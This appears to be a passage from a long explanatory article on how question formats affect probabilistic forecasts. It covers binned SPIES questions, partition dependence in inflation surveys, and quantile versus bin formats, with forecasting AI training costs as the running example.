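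Hit rates alone can't show that the forecasts were better. A participant who gave 10% to every decade for every president would have had ranges 90 years wide and a hit rate of about 90%, but the forecasts would have contained no information about any president. In all three experiments, the midpoints of the SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth than those of the ordinary ranges, so the higher hit rates came from the extra width. A proper score would show whether that width improved the forecasts overall, but Haran and colleagues did not report one.

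Haran and colleagues did report that the benefit carried over to a different format. People who gave ordinary ranges after using SPIES made them 20.8 years wide on average, compared with 15.6 years for people who gave ordinary ranges first. Practice does not seem to explain this, because ranges did not grow from the first to the last president within a set of eight. They concluded that SPIES had changed how people think about uncertainty, which no earlier method had done. Haran ran three more experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, and found that the effect was conditional. In one, it appeared even when the two estimates were unrelated. In another, it appeared when participants had a fairly uniform set of values in mind and then saw a form with a much wider range, but not when their set of values was diverse. In the last, it vanished when participants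 had seen the values for either a very short or a very long time. Haran's explanation is that people begin to doubt their estimates when what they know clashes with what the form lists. If so, a forecaster who already knows that AI costs can vary enormously might not learn much from seeing the extremes on a form.

### The task-demand objection

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, published online in 2022, Hu and Simmons doubted that the wider ranges showed what people believed. They argue that people who see a row of bins may feel they should put some probability in most of them, including bins they consider impossible. This pressure, which psychologists call task demand, would widen the computed range without making anyone less confident.

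The rule for computing the range makes it very sensitive to small probabilities in the outer bins. Suppose a form asks what percentage of people prefer pancakes to waffles and offers ten bins of ten points each. One participant is sure that the answer is between 41% and 60% and puts 50% in each of those two bins, so the computed 90% range is 18 points wide. Another participant believes the same thing but feels obliged to put 3% in each of the other eight bins, which leaves 38% for each of the middle two. The computed range is now 67 points wide.

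Hu and Simmons found some signs of this. In two of their studies, some participants first ticked every range that might possibly contain the answer, then gave probabilities to all the ranges on the next page. In both studies, more than 60% of these participants gave some probability to a range they had not ticked. This doesn't prove the objection, because a person might leave out a range that seems to have a 1% chance, then sensibly give it 1% when asked for a number. Hu and Simmons say they did not design their studies to test for task demand directly.

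### Asking everyone the same confidence question

Haran and colleagues had measured overconfidence with a different instrument in each group. Hu and Simmons avoided this problem by asking every participant for a best guess, randomly choosing some of them to fill in a full set of bins, and then measuring everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way. They ran ten preregistered studies with more than 11,000 participants. In half of the studies, people forecast American football or basketball games, and in the other half they estimated how many survey respondents would prefer, say, pizza to pasta.

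Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that their guess was right or nearly right. For the points a team would score, "nearly right" usually meant within five points. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on the guess, double or nothing. Participants in that study gave their guesses a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% were. People were overconfident in every group of every study, so anything that raised their confidence made their overconfidence worse.

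Nine of the studies had a control group that gave only a best guess. In eight of them, people who filled in the bins were more confident than the control group, by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points on the nine-point scale. They also gave their guesses a higher chance of being right, by about 2 to 5 percentage points, though this increase was not statistically significant in three of the eight. The ninth study found no effect on either measure, and neither did the remaining study, which compared the bins only with an ordinary 90% range. These effects are small, but Hu and Simmons had expected the bins to lower confidence, and no study found a significant decrease.

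Confidence rose whether people filled in the bins before or after making their guess, and the order made little difference, so a wish to defend an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. Hu and Simmons also tried other exercises that ought to make people doubt themselves. Asking for a second-best and third-best guess tended to raise confidence too, and asking how surprising each range would be did not lower it. Ticking the possible ranges lowered confidence slightly in one study and had no effect in two others, but confidence went up again when people then gave probabilities to the ranges they had ticked. The increase therefore seems to come from assigning probabilities, not just from looking at the full range of outcomes.

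Their explanation is that people see their own beliefs reflected in the probabilities they assign. Most participants gave more than half of the probability to the three bins nearest their guess, and those who gave these bins the most tended to be the most confident. Someone who has just given an outcome 2% may take that as a reason to dismiss it.

Hu and Simmons replicated the wider ranges. In most of the studies where they could make the comparison, the 90% ranges computed from the bins were significantly wider than the ones people stated directly. They did not replicate the carry-over to later ordinary ranges, although they describe their test as cleaner than the original. Together with Haran's mixed results, this makes the carry-over the weakest claim for SPIES, so organisers should not expect a round of binned questions to train forecasters for quantile questions.

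The study with the bet gives another reason to distrust the width of a range as a measure of how sure someone feels. The confidence rating and the stated probability both predicted who would bet (a correlation of 0.28). The width of a directly stated 90% range hardly did (−0.05), and the width of a computed range did only slightly better (−0.11).

### Why the distributions are still too narrow

Giving a probability to every bin does not make people well calibrated, even when they understand that their knowledge is limited. To find out why, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked about a randomly chosen member of a population, such as the commuting time of a random full-time worker in Philadelphia. Commuting times differ from worker to worker, and the forecaster doesn't know exactly how they differ. A calibrated forecast has to include both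 kinds of uncertainty, so it should be wider than the real spread of commuting times.

Soll and colleagues used census data to find the real distribution for most of their questions. They measured how concentrated each distribution was with a version of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, on a scale from 0 (equal probability in every bin) to 1 (all the probability in one bin). They also calculated how concentrated each participant's answer should have been, given how well that participant had ranked the bins. In their first experiment, 594 people answered five questions each, and about half of them learned the median of the real distribution before answering.

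| | Participants' answers | Real distribution | Justified by participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the median | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
| Told the median | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |

Participants' distributions had nearly the same spread as the actual outcomes, but they were far too narrow given what participants knew. On average, participants gave their favoured bins about 10 percentage points too much probability. Learning the median helped them put the probability in the right place, which is why the last column goes up. But people who had not been told the median gave equally narrow distributions, even though they knew less and should have given wider ones.

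In their second experiment, with 672 participants, Soll and colleagues tried to make people think about what they didn't know. They told some participants the most common bin for the first three questions, then announced that they would stop giving this hint. Losing the hint had no measurable effect on how concentrated the answers were.

The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a maths quiz, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group estimated what share of the population was in the most common of five bins, whichever bin that was. The other group picked the bin they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random person would be in it. Someone who isn't certain which bin is most common should give a lower answer to the second question than to the first. For example, suppose a participant believes that the most common bin holds 40% of workers, is 60% sure of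 having picked it, and thinks that the picked bin holds 20% otherwise. That participant should answer 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 32%. The two groups gave almost the same average, 42% for the most common bin and 41% for the picked one. The bins that people picked actually held 28%.

Some participants also rated how sure they were of the most common bin. Those who felt unsure gave lower probabilities, as they should. Those who felt very sure gave higher probabilities than the other group gave for the biggest bin, which makes no sense, because being sure of the bin can at most make the two numbers equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) later published a version of the work with four experiments that reached the same conclusion. The equivalent mistake in forecasting training costs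 would be to copy the scatter of past costs around their trend and ignore the chance that the trend is about to change.

### What a forecasting tournament would score

Haran and colleagues and Hu and Simmons measured different things, so both sets of results can be true. Bins can widen a person's 90% range without making the person less confident. The participant who gave 38% to each of two bins and 3% to each of the rest has a 90% range that covers two thirds of the scale, but has also put 76% on a 20-point stretch and may well feel surer of the guess than before.

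A tournament that uses binned questions scores the probabilities in the bins. It doesn't matter to the score whether the forecaster believes in the 3% or only felt that the form required it. This makes the wider ranges worth having if people would otherwise be overprecise, even if Hu and Simmons are right about task demand. The two invented participants can show how much. Adding up the squared errors over all ten bins, as a Brier score does, gives these results (lower is better):

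| | 50% in each of two bins | 38% in each of two bins, 3% in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in one of the two bins | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Outcome in another bin | 1.50 | 1.24 |

The wider forecast has the better average score unless the outcome lands in the two favoured bins more than 88% of the time. Both participants were certain it would land there, but people who are that sure are often wrong, and 90% ranges often contain the truth only half the time. The wider forecast has an even greater advantage under the log score, because the narrow forecast gets an infinite penalty the first time it misses.

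The rise in confidence matters more outside scoring. Forecasters who give a full distribution and are then asked "how likely is your best guess to be nearly right?" will probably give a worse answer than if they were asked only that question. Those who feel confirmed in their guess might also be slower to change it when news arrives, although the experiments did not test this. The rise may be temporary. Hu and Simmons found that it was largest for the first prediction and shrank over the next three, and tournament forecasters often answer dozens of questions. The experiments included only members of the public, so the effect on experts is unknown.

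The extra width in AI forecasts is less reassuring if forecasters put some of their probability in the outer bins only because the form listed them. In that case, the organiser partly determines the forecast by choosing how many outer bins to list.

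## How the choice of ranges moves the answer

Partition dependence is the change in a forecast when a question writer divides the same range of outcomes into different bins. It can affect any binned question about compute or training costs. Most of the researchers who measured it randomly assigned people to different bins, so they can attribute the difference in forecasts to the bins. They asked about stock indexes, inflation and similar quantities, not about AI.

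### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people who see a list of bins start by giving each one an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe two of the experiments behind this claim.

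In one experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society forecast how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw four bins for 1,000 members or fewer and one bin for anything above that. The other half saw one bin for 1,000 or fewer and four bins above. In the other experiment, MBA students forecast where two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, would close at the end of the year. The last digit of each student's phone number decided which bins they saw for which index, so the assignment was close to random.

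| Forecast | Median if the event is one bin | Median if the event is several bins |
|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (one bin of five) | 27% (four of five) |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 50% (three of four) |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 75% (three of four) |

The typical student knew nothing about the Jakarta index (the median was 0 on a ten-point knowledge scale) and gave every range exactly the same probability. The median for the NASDAQ was 7, and the effect was half as large. Knowledge reduces the effect, but even the decision analysts, who study probability judgments for a living, gave one event more than twice the probability when it was split into four ranges.

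An older explanation was that people forget outcomes that the list leaves out. Fox and Clemen tested this with a question about which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. The probability people gave to "a school other than Wharton" did not rise when the option was spelled out as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", but it did rise when each of those schools had its own line. Haran and colleagues credited the SPIES method with bringing neglected values to mind, but this result suggests that the separate boxes also have an effect of their own.

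### A weighted average of belief and equal share

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a simple model of this behaviour. A person whose own probability for an event is p, and who sees the event as k bins out of n, reports a weighted average:

Reported probability = w × k/n + (1 − w) × p

Here w is the weight on the equal share. A person with w = 0 reports their actual belief, and a person with w = 1 gives every bin the same probability.

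The experiments give a rough idea of w. The equal share for "more than 1,000 members" was 20% for one group of decision analysts and 80% for the other, a difference of 60 points, and their medians differed by 15 points. That implies a weight of 15/60, or 25%, and an underlying belief of about 9%. The same calculation gives 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for the Jakarta index. (These are medians of different people, so the weights are only approximate.)

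The invented forecaster of training costs believes that there is a 5% chance of a cost above $10 billion. With the decision analysts' weight of 25%, the answers would be:

| Question | Equal share for "above $10 billion" | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion, $1–3 billion, $3–10 billion, over $10 billion | 25% | 10% |
| Up to $10 billion, $10–30 billion, $30–100 billion, over $100 billion | 75% | 22.5% |
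| Threshold question: will the cost exceed $10 billion? | 50% | 16.25% |

The belief is the same in every row. Someone who already expects very expensive training runs would naturally write the second set of bins, and would then get answers that seem to confirm that expectation.

The last row assumes that people treat a threshold question as two bins, "yes" and "no". Some evidence supports this. University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median probability of 30% that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. When the question was how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind, the median was 15%. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that Ding and Feldman repeated most of the studies from the same project with 603 Americans. They found support for partition dependence in most scenarios,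 but most of the effects were smaller than the originals, and two of the eleven were indistinguishable from zero.

The weighted average can't be quite right, because with w at 25% and four bins, nobody could report less than 6.25% for a bin, and many people report zero for some bins. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) gives a version without this minimum. The person raises each belief to a power λ between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With λ = 0.75, the forecaster's 5% becomes 7.8% in the first set of bins, and a bin that seems nearly impossible still gets a small probability. When Suleymanov fitted this formula to data from a coin-flip experiment, it did much better overall than assuming that people report their true beliefs. But it did worse for some ways of dividing the outcomes into bins, unless λ could change with the bins. An analyst therefore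 can't estimate the pull once and subtract it from every later forecast.

### Inflation surveys with shifted and stretched bins

Central banks regularly ask households for probabilistic forecasts of inflation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses ten bins centred on zero, ranging from deflation (falling prices) of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. In December 2021, when inflation was about 7%, Becker, Duersch and Eife randomly gave about 1,300 Americans either these bins or one of 12 altered versions for their paper *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023).

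| Bins | Range before the open-ended bins | Average forecast | Average uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −12% to 12% | 5.6% | 3.1 points |
| Shifted down 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.3% | 3.8 points |
| Shifted up 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.2% | 3.5 points |
| Four times as narrow | −3% to 3% | 2.6% | 1.1 points |
| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 points |
| Four times as wide | −48% to 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 points |

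Some of these differences depend on where the analyst ends the open-ended bins, especially in the version shifted down 12 points, where one such bin holds every positive inflation rate. The probability of deflation doesn't depend on that choice, because all the shifted versions have a boundary at zero. It averaged 9% with the original bins, 36% with the bins shifted down and 3% with the bins shifted up.

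No single weight makes the weighted average fit these answers. Deflation had five of the ten bins in the original version, nine in the version shifted down and one in the version shifted up. Shifting the bins down raised the probability of deflation from 9% to 36%, which implies a weight of about 66% on the equal share. Shifting them up lowered it from 9% to 3%, which implies about 16%. Respondents may also have taken the position of the bins as a hint about which inflation rates were plausible.

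The effect on uncertainty has a simpler cause. People used about six bins on average regardless of bin width, so doubling the width nearly doubled the computed uncertainty. The spread of a binned forecast therefore partly reflects the width of the bins, as well as how unsure people are.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that the bins had less influence on people with more education or financial knowledge. That fits poorly with the NASDAQ result, although people can know about finance in general without having a view on next year's inflation. They also asked everyone for a single best guess afterwards, and the shifted bins had no significant effect on it. With about 100 people per version, they could have missed a small effect, but the bins seem to have changed how people filled in the form more than what they expected.

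Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, repeated two of the changes with more than 4,000 households in June 2022. Splitting the bins near zero into narrower ones raised the probability households gave to inflation between −2% and 2% by 54%, compared with 57% in the United States. In the published version, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn that binned questions may produce spurious changes in reported inflation uncertainty.

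### Bins compared with scenarios and point predictions

Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, asked thousands of American households about inflation in November 2020 in three ways, two of them without bins. The households filled in the New York bins, divided 100 points between a low, a medium and a high inflation rate that they named themselves, and gave one best guess. The same people answered every version, so differences between people can't explain the gaps between formats, but the researchers didn't randomise the format.

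After an adjustment for extreme answers, the average inflation forecast was 2.5% from the bins, 3.6% from the best guesses and 4.1% from the scenarios. The biggest disagreement was about deflation, which got about a third of the probability in the bins and about 1% in the scenarios. Nearly 30% of households gave some probability to all ten bins, including deflation of more than 12%, which last happened in 1921. For unemployment, the bins gave a higher forecast than the scenarios, 10.5% compared with 8.8%.

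A tendency to spread probability equally across the bins would explain both results. Equal shares give an average of zero for the inflation bins. For the unemployment bins, which ran from "less than 4%" to "more than 20%", they give an average of nearly 11% if the top bin ends at 25%. The bins moved each forecast towards its equal-share average. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, and Boctor and colleagues did not vary the bins to test it.

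Inflation over the following year was 6.9%, so the scenarios came closer than the bins, but one surprising year says little about which format is more accurate. Scenarios have problems of their own. About a quarter of the households effectively gave a single inflation rate with 100% probability. Without the adjustment for extreme answers, the average scenario forecast was 11.6%. The typical spread was also much narrower, at 1.4 points against 4.0 for the bins, so switching from bins to scenarios could easily make overprecision worse. (The paper's introduction says that scenarios show more uncertainty, but its own table shows less.)

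Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, randomised the question format. In a Frankfurt laboratory, 282 students estimated five quantities, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature on a past day. Half gave probabilities for four bins, and the other half gave three point predictions, each with a different penalty for missing.

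The penalties work like the quantile score, so they elicit quantiles without any mention of probability. A student who loses three times as much for guessing too high as for guessing too low should name the 25% point. Equal penalties give the median, and a triple penalty for guessing too low gives the 75% point.

The students who made point predictions answered the first question 25% faster than those with bins, who took 96 seconds. By the last question the gap was 11% and no longer statistically significant. The students who made point predictions may have been faster partly because they typed three numbers instead of four. They also found the tasks somewhat less difficult and felt less insecure.

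The relative accuracy of the two formats depended on how much the students knew. Before students received any hints, the formats were about equally accurate on four of the five tasks. Point predictions were worse on the dots task, apparently because the bins told students roughly how many dots to expect. After a strong hint, point predictions improved more than the bins did. They also more closely matched students' later decisions to accept or refuse an offer to trade a fixed sum for the uncertain outcome. In both formats, students gave distributions that were too narrow (overprecise) on a task about numbered balls and too wide for the dice.

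In a small follow-up with 45 people and 225 dots, Eyting and Schmidt moved the bins up by 50 dots, and the average estimate rose by about 40. Halving the width of the bins cut the computed standard deviation by roughly 11 dots, from about 14. Some of that drop may come from the calculation, which treats an open-ended bin as no wider than its neighbour.

This result suggests that bins help when the question writer knows where the answer lies, because they give information to people who have none. Someone writing a question about AI costs several years from now does not know where the answer lies, so the bins would pass on the writer's guess. This is an inference from tasks involving dots and dice, and a panel of experts might behave differently.

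### Quantities that grow quickly

Inflation can move outside a survey's bins within a year or two. Respondents to the Bundesbank's survey gave its top bin, 12% or more, between 2% and 4% of the probability before February 2022 and more than 11% by September 2022. A quantity that multiplies every year can move outside the bins within a single forecast period.

Suppose the record training cost is $1 billion, and a survey asks what the record will be in three years. The bins are $1–2 billion, $2–3 billion, $3–4 billion, $4–5 billion and over $5 billion. Any growth above about 71% a year ends in the top bin, so a forecaster who expects costs to double each year ($8 billion) and one who expects them to quadruple ($64 billion) would give almost the same answers. If the analyst gives the top bin the same width as its neighbour, as *Households' probabilistic inflation expectations in high-inflation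 regimes* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2023) does for inflation, nobody's average forecast can exceed $5.5 billion.

People are also likely to put too little probability in such a bin. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the cost will pass $5 billion would report 72.5% if they gave 25% weight to an equal split across the bins. The closest randomised test is the American survey with bins shifted down 12 points, where one open-ended bin covered all positive inflation rates. People gave those rates a 64% probability, compared with 91% when five bins covered them. They were forecasting inflation rates, not a growing quantity, so applying the result to training costs is an inference.

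Moving the bins upwards helps when answers pile up in the top bin, but it makes forecasts harder to compare over time. In June 2022, Becker and colleagues compared the Bundesbank's usual bins with a set shifted up by four points, which made the top bin 16% or more. The probability in the top bin fell from 7.9% to 2.8%, and the average forecast computed from the bins rose from 6.6% to 7.2%. That brought it closer to the best guesses people had just given, which were about 8.1% in both groups. But an organiser who moves the bins between two waves of a survey will see forecasts rise even if nobody has changed their mind. The organiser can measure this jump by randomly giving half the people in one wave the old bins and the other half the new ones.

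Linear and logarithmic bins should also lead to different answers. Five linear bins might be up to $2.5 billion, $2.5–5 billion, $5–7.5 billion, $7.5–10 billion and over $10 billion, while five logarithmic bins might be up to $1 billion, $1–3 billion, $3–10 billion, $10–30 billion and over $30 billion. The equal share for a cost above $10 billion is 20% in the linear set and 40% in the logarithmic one. With a 25% weight on the equal share, the invented forecaster's 5% becomes 8.75% or 13.75%. These figures come from the model, not from an experiment on AI costs. Logarithmic bins cover a wider range before the open-ended bin starts, which is a good reason to prefer them for compute and cost, but they do not remove partition dependence. The stock-index bins that Fox and Clemen used roughly doubled at each step, and the students' answers still followed them.

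A question about a benchmark scored from 0% to 100% has no open-ended top bin, but its writer can still skew the forecast by listing, for example, five bins above the current best score and one below it.

One remedy is to build the bins around each person's own forecast. *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2024) reports a Bundesbank experiment in which a random subset of households first gave a best guess and then saw bins centred on it. Their answers were more consistent, and they used the open-ended bins less. The consistency is weak evidence of better forecasts, because people who favour the middle of a form would automatically agree with their own guess. The method still has an advantage for fast-growing quantities, because someone who expects $64 billion gets bins around $64 billion.

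## Quantiles against ranges: the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

Quantile questions have no bins, so the question writer can't misplace them. In the spring of 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which has also run a forecasting tournament and an expert panel on AI, tested quantile questions against binned ones. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. It randomised the formats, but its 1,147 participants were members of the public answering questions about finance, politics, energy and similar subjects, so it is not a study of AI forecasts.

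The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know which format is better at telling good forecasters from bad ones. The experiments on SPIES were instead meant to make people less overprecise.

### The same questions in two formats

For each question, forecasters predicted the future value of a regularly measured quantity, such as the price of a US dollar in Russian roubles on May 31, 2024. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, describe an earlier pilot in the same project. The pilot's questions came from past tournaments and all concerned time series, so that researchers could reuse them with later dates.

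In the quantile format, participants gave five values for the dollar, one for each of the probabilities 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the binned format, they divided 100% among five bins: below 80 roubles, 80–85, 85–90, 90–95, and 95 or more.

The researchers arranged the questions in five sets of six. Each participant answered two sets in the first of five forecasting surveys and the same two sets in the last, about a month later, with the quantile and bin formats swapped. The other three sets filled the surveys in between, and participants got the sets in random order. Because the same people answered the same questions in both formats, differences in question difficulty or forecaster skill cannot explain a gap between the formats.

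(The five sets contain 30 questions, but Zhu and colleagues count 36 in their abstract. The difference is probably a sixth set, which Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues list in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a later analysis of the project's data.)

### How consistently each format ranked people

Zhu and colleagues scored the quantile answers with the S-score, a version of the quantile score. They scored the bin forecasts with the ordinal Brier score, which treats each of the four boundaries between bins as a threshold question and averages the four Brier scores. Lower scores are better on both measures.

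Their first measure of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether people who do well on one question in a set also do well on the others. For a set of k questions:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k question scores / variance of the total scores)

If scores on different questions are unrelated, the variance of people's totals equals the sum of the question variances, and alpha is 0. If the same people do well on every question, the totals spread out much further and alpha approaches 1. Test designers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for a usable test.

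| Question set | Bins, first survey | Quantiles, first survey | Bins, last survey | Quantiles, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The quantile format had the higher alpha in all ten comparisons, averaging 0.67 against 0.36 for bins. Zhu and colleagues say six quantile questions can be enough for acceptable reliability, although only three of the ten quantile alphas reach 0.7. A standard formula for lengthening a test implies that an organiser would need about seven quantile questions to reach 0.7, or about 25 binned ones, if the extra questions behaved like those in the experiment. Few questions about AI quantities resolve in any one year, so the difference in question numbers would matter to someone running an AI panel.

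The bins did worst on sets A and D in both surveys. Each set had the same bins and outcomes both times, so a few badly placed bins or odd outcomes could have worsened its results in both surveys.

The second measure was the correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last. It was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins, where 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions and 0 that the first survey gave no information about the last. Because the formats swapped, a person's two quantile scores came from different questions, so people repeating their earlier answers can't explain the 0.58. Noise in the scores limits how strongly they can correlate. Given the average alphas, the correlation could have reached only about 0.67 for quantiles and 0.36 for bins even if nobody's skill had changed.

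Finally, Zhu and colleagues used people's accuracy in the three middle surveys to predict their accuracy in the first and last. The predictions accounted for 66% of the differences between people with quantiles (R² = 0.66) and 17% with bins (R² = 0.17).

They call this out-of-sample prediction, but the sample is of questions, not periods of time. The first survey came before the middle ones, and the questions seem to have resolved at about the same time. So the experiment can't show whether the best forecasters of spring 2024 would still have been the best a year later.

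### Why scores from bins tell less

To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues simulated forecasters with different amounts of error and scored them in both formats. When the expected outcome occurred, the binned scores fell within a narrow range. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities and got lucky could get a perfect binned score. The quantile format identified the simulated forecasters' skill with fewer questions than the binned format.

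Four invented answers to the dollar question show both effects. A careful forecaster gives the five bins 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, which corresponds to quantiles of 80, 85, 87.5, 90 and 95 roubles. An uninformed one gives every bin 20%. Two reckless ones are certain that the dollar will pass 95 roubles, but one has quantiles running from 96 to 104 and the other from 180 to 220. The table gives their ordinal Brier scores and their average quantile scores. (For the uninformed forecaster, the calculation makes the two outer bins 5 roubles wide.)

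| Forecaster | Bins, dollar at 87 | Bins, dollar at 97 | Quantiles, dollar at 87 | Quantiles, dollar at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Uninformed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Reckless, expects 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Reckless, expects 200 | 0.50 | 0 | 103.8 | 93.8 |

With the dollar at 87, the binned scores of the careful and uninformed forecasters are only 0.07 apart, and nobody can do worse than 0.50. With the dollar at 97, the binned ranking reverses and both reckless forecasters get a perfect score. The quantile score also rewards the lucky guess of 100, so neither format removes luck from a single surprise. But guesses of 100 and 200 get the same binned score, while the guess of 200 gets a terrible quantile score whether the dollar is at 87 or 97.

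This strength may also make the format look more reliable than it is. A few wild answers can dominate a quantile score, and someone who gives wild answers in one survey will probably do it again in the next. Some of the answers that Setti and colleagues plot from these data were more than nine standard deviations from the outcome, based on the quantity's past variation. If many participants gave such answers, the high alphas partly reflect how easy it is to spot people who are careless or confused. A panel of AI researchers would presumably include fewer of them, so the advantage of quantiles might shrink.

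### Quantiles in the wrong order

Zhu and colleagues also found that quantile questions confuse people. The five values should rise from the 5% point to the 95% point, but some participants' values did not. Some participants gave their highest value at 5% and their lowest at 95%, probably because they read "this value or less" as "this value or more". Others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, such as 85, 90, 95, 90, 85, and may have been trying to draw the distribution.

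Their poster gives examples of these lists but not how common they were, and their abstract reports only that errors and signs of misunderstanding were more frequent with quantiles than with bins. In a much older experiment, described in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) asked people on Mechanical Turk for seven quantiles on one page, in order from lowest to highest. Only about 40% of the answers were in order.

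If the careful forecaster makes this mistake and enters the same five values in reverse order, the average quantile score rises by 6.4 whatever the outcome. With the dollar at 87 roubles, it rises from 0.9 to 7.3, much worse than the uninformed forecaster's 1.8. People who misread the question in every survey would therefore look like consistently bad forecasters, which again raises the format's reliability without measuring anyone's knowledge of the rouble.

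Software can reject a list that is out of order, or sort it. Sorting always improves the quantile score of such a list, and it fully corrects a list entered backwards. Sorting the bell-shaped list would give 85, 85, 90, 90, 95, which is coherent but may have little to do with what the person believed.

### Reliability and accuracy

These results don't show that quantile forecasts are more accurate than binned ones. If every participant's ranges were half as wide as they should be, the format could still rank people just as consistently. The scores for the two formats are also in different units, so they aren't directly comparable. A fair test would calculate bin probabilities from each person's quantiles, then score those and the person's binned forecasts with the same ordinal Brier score. The experiment collected the data for this test, but Zhu and colleagues base their conclusions on reliability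 and recommend quantiles especially to organisers who want to find talented forecasters.

The wider project aimed to identify talented forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-hour test that includes quantile questions and explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. Two thirds of the superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments) scored above the test's 75th percentile. Someone running an AI panel could use such a test to decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily, although the people who best forecast food prices and exchange rates may not be the best at forecasting training costs.

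Setti and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates an expected forecast for each question and gives the highest skill rating to people whose answers match it, whatever the outcome. The rating predicted people's accuracy on other questions well, probably because it ignores lucky guesses. But if a whole group underestimates AI progress, the person with the best rating will too.

An earlier experiment that did measure accuracy found a slight advantage in the other direction. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways to build a cumulative distribution. In one, participants named values to match a probability shown on a wheel. In the other, the researchers fixed the values and participants judged the probabilities. Fixing the values was slightly but consistently better for accuracy, precision and keeping the answers in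 order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. David Budescu also worked on the 2024 experiment. The two results are compatible because the 2008 fixed-value method resembled a series of threshold questions more than a set of bins, and because a format can be slightly more accurate on average but worse at distinguishing between people.

### Drawing the distribution

Organisers can also let forecasters build a histogram of the whole distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild tested this with a task in which they knew what people ought to believe. They showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one at a time, for 0.6 seconds each, and then asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. Some people, chosen at random, built a histogram by clicking 100 virtual balls into ten columns. Others stated seven quantiles, described in plain words as the values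 of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls when lined up from lowest to highest.

| | Drawn histogram | Stated quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the 1–10 scale | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Share of the true distribution inside the 80% range | 82% | 48% |

The stated quantiles were too close to the middle of the scale, so the ranges built from them were far too narrow. When people saw the same numbers in a different order, the quantiles moved by 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the histograms. Discarding every list of quantiles that was out of order helped, but the 40% of people who remained still had errors 26% larger than those who drew histograms.

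The histogram is a binned question, so this result favours bins over quantiles on accuracy. However, its ten columns were exactly the ten possible values, so nobody could have chosen bad bins for this task. The participants also knew the answer in a sense, because they had just seen it.

The way people fill in the bins matters too. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared this kind of ball-by-ball interface with a slider for each bin, in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. The balls usually gave more accurate distributions, but the results were mixed when the true distribution was right-skewed, with most of the probability in the low bins and a long tail above. Hu and Simmons tracked the clicks and found that slider users were more likely to start with the lowest bin. They also tended to put too much probability there, an error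 that can help when the quantity is right-skewed. When one study reversed the order of the sliders, their disadvantage moved from left-skewed to right-skewed distributions.

The differences were small. Hu and Simmons report that in the first study, when the true distribution was symmetric, the largest gap between a person's cumulative distribution and the true one averaged 15 percentage points with the balls and 18 with the sliders. The Forecasting Research Institute's binned questions appear to have used sliders, so a better interface might have narrowed their disadvantage a little.

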